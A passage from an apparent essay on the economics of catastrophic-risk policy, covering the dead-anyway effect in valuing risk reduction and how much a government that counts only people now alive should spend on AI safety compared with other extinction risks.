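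Pratt and Zeckhauser also describe an opposite effect. Large payments make a person poorer, so a town whose residents share a small risk might pay more in total to remove it than one resident would if they faced the whole risk alone.

Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that the dead-anyway effect can also reverse for people who care about their heirs, if their death would cost the family a salary and they cannot buy life insurance. Money might then do more good after their death than before it. Evidence from real people is inconclusive. In one survey they cite, most people offered more for a reduction in risk when the starting risk was lower.

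Timing is another reason to doubt that the effect applies to a whole society. In Russian roulette, you have no chance to enjoy your money before the trigger is pulled. But if a government raises taxes for AI safety ten years before superintelligence arrives, people give up things they would have enjoyed in those ten years even if everyone later died. The effect remains only to the extent that the government pays by cutting long-term investments, such as a railway that nobody would use until after the danger. Pratt and Zeckhauser give a different reason why governments should correct for the effect when they spend public money, which is that the money comes from everyone and most taxpayers are not about to die. That reason fails for extinction, because it threatens all taxpayers equally.

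### Governments that count only people now alive

Thorstad's result matters much less to a government that counts only benefits to people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis does. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures may be cheap enough for these benefits alone to justify them, and says his argument does little to challenge such measures.

People alive today will die within decades even if humanity survives for a million years. At the yearly death rate Bostrom uses, they have about 40 years left on average. If other dangers added a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, that would fall to about 37 years. Surviving AI would then be worth only 8% less to them, whereas in Thorstad's model, raising the risk per century from 1% to 20% makes survival worth 95% less. For a government that considers only people alive today, a policy that removes a tenth of the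 risk from AI is worth about ten times as much when that risk is 50% as when it is 5%, and it makes little difference whether the other dangers end in one century or in twenty.

Later risks matter more if AI greatly extends people's lives. Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years in that case. A 1% risk of extinction per century would reduce it to about 1,230 years, and a 20% risk would reduce it to about 340. A government that hopes for such long lives should therefore care a lot about what happens after superintelligence arrives, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

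Martin and Pindyck's result applies fully to such a government, because the result depends on how much people can afford to give up. If the government plans to spend a tenth of GDP on AI safety, it should decide at the same time how much to spend on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.
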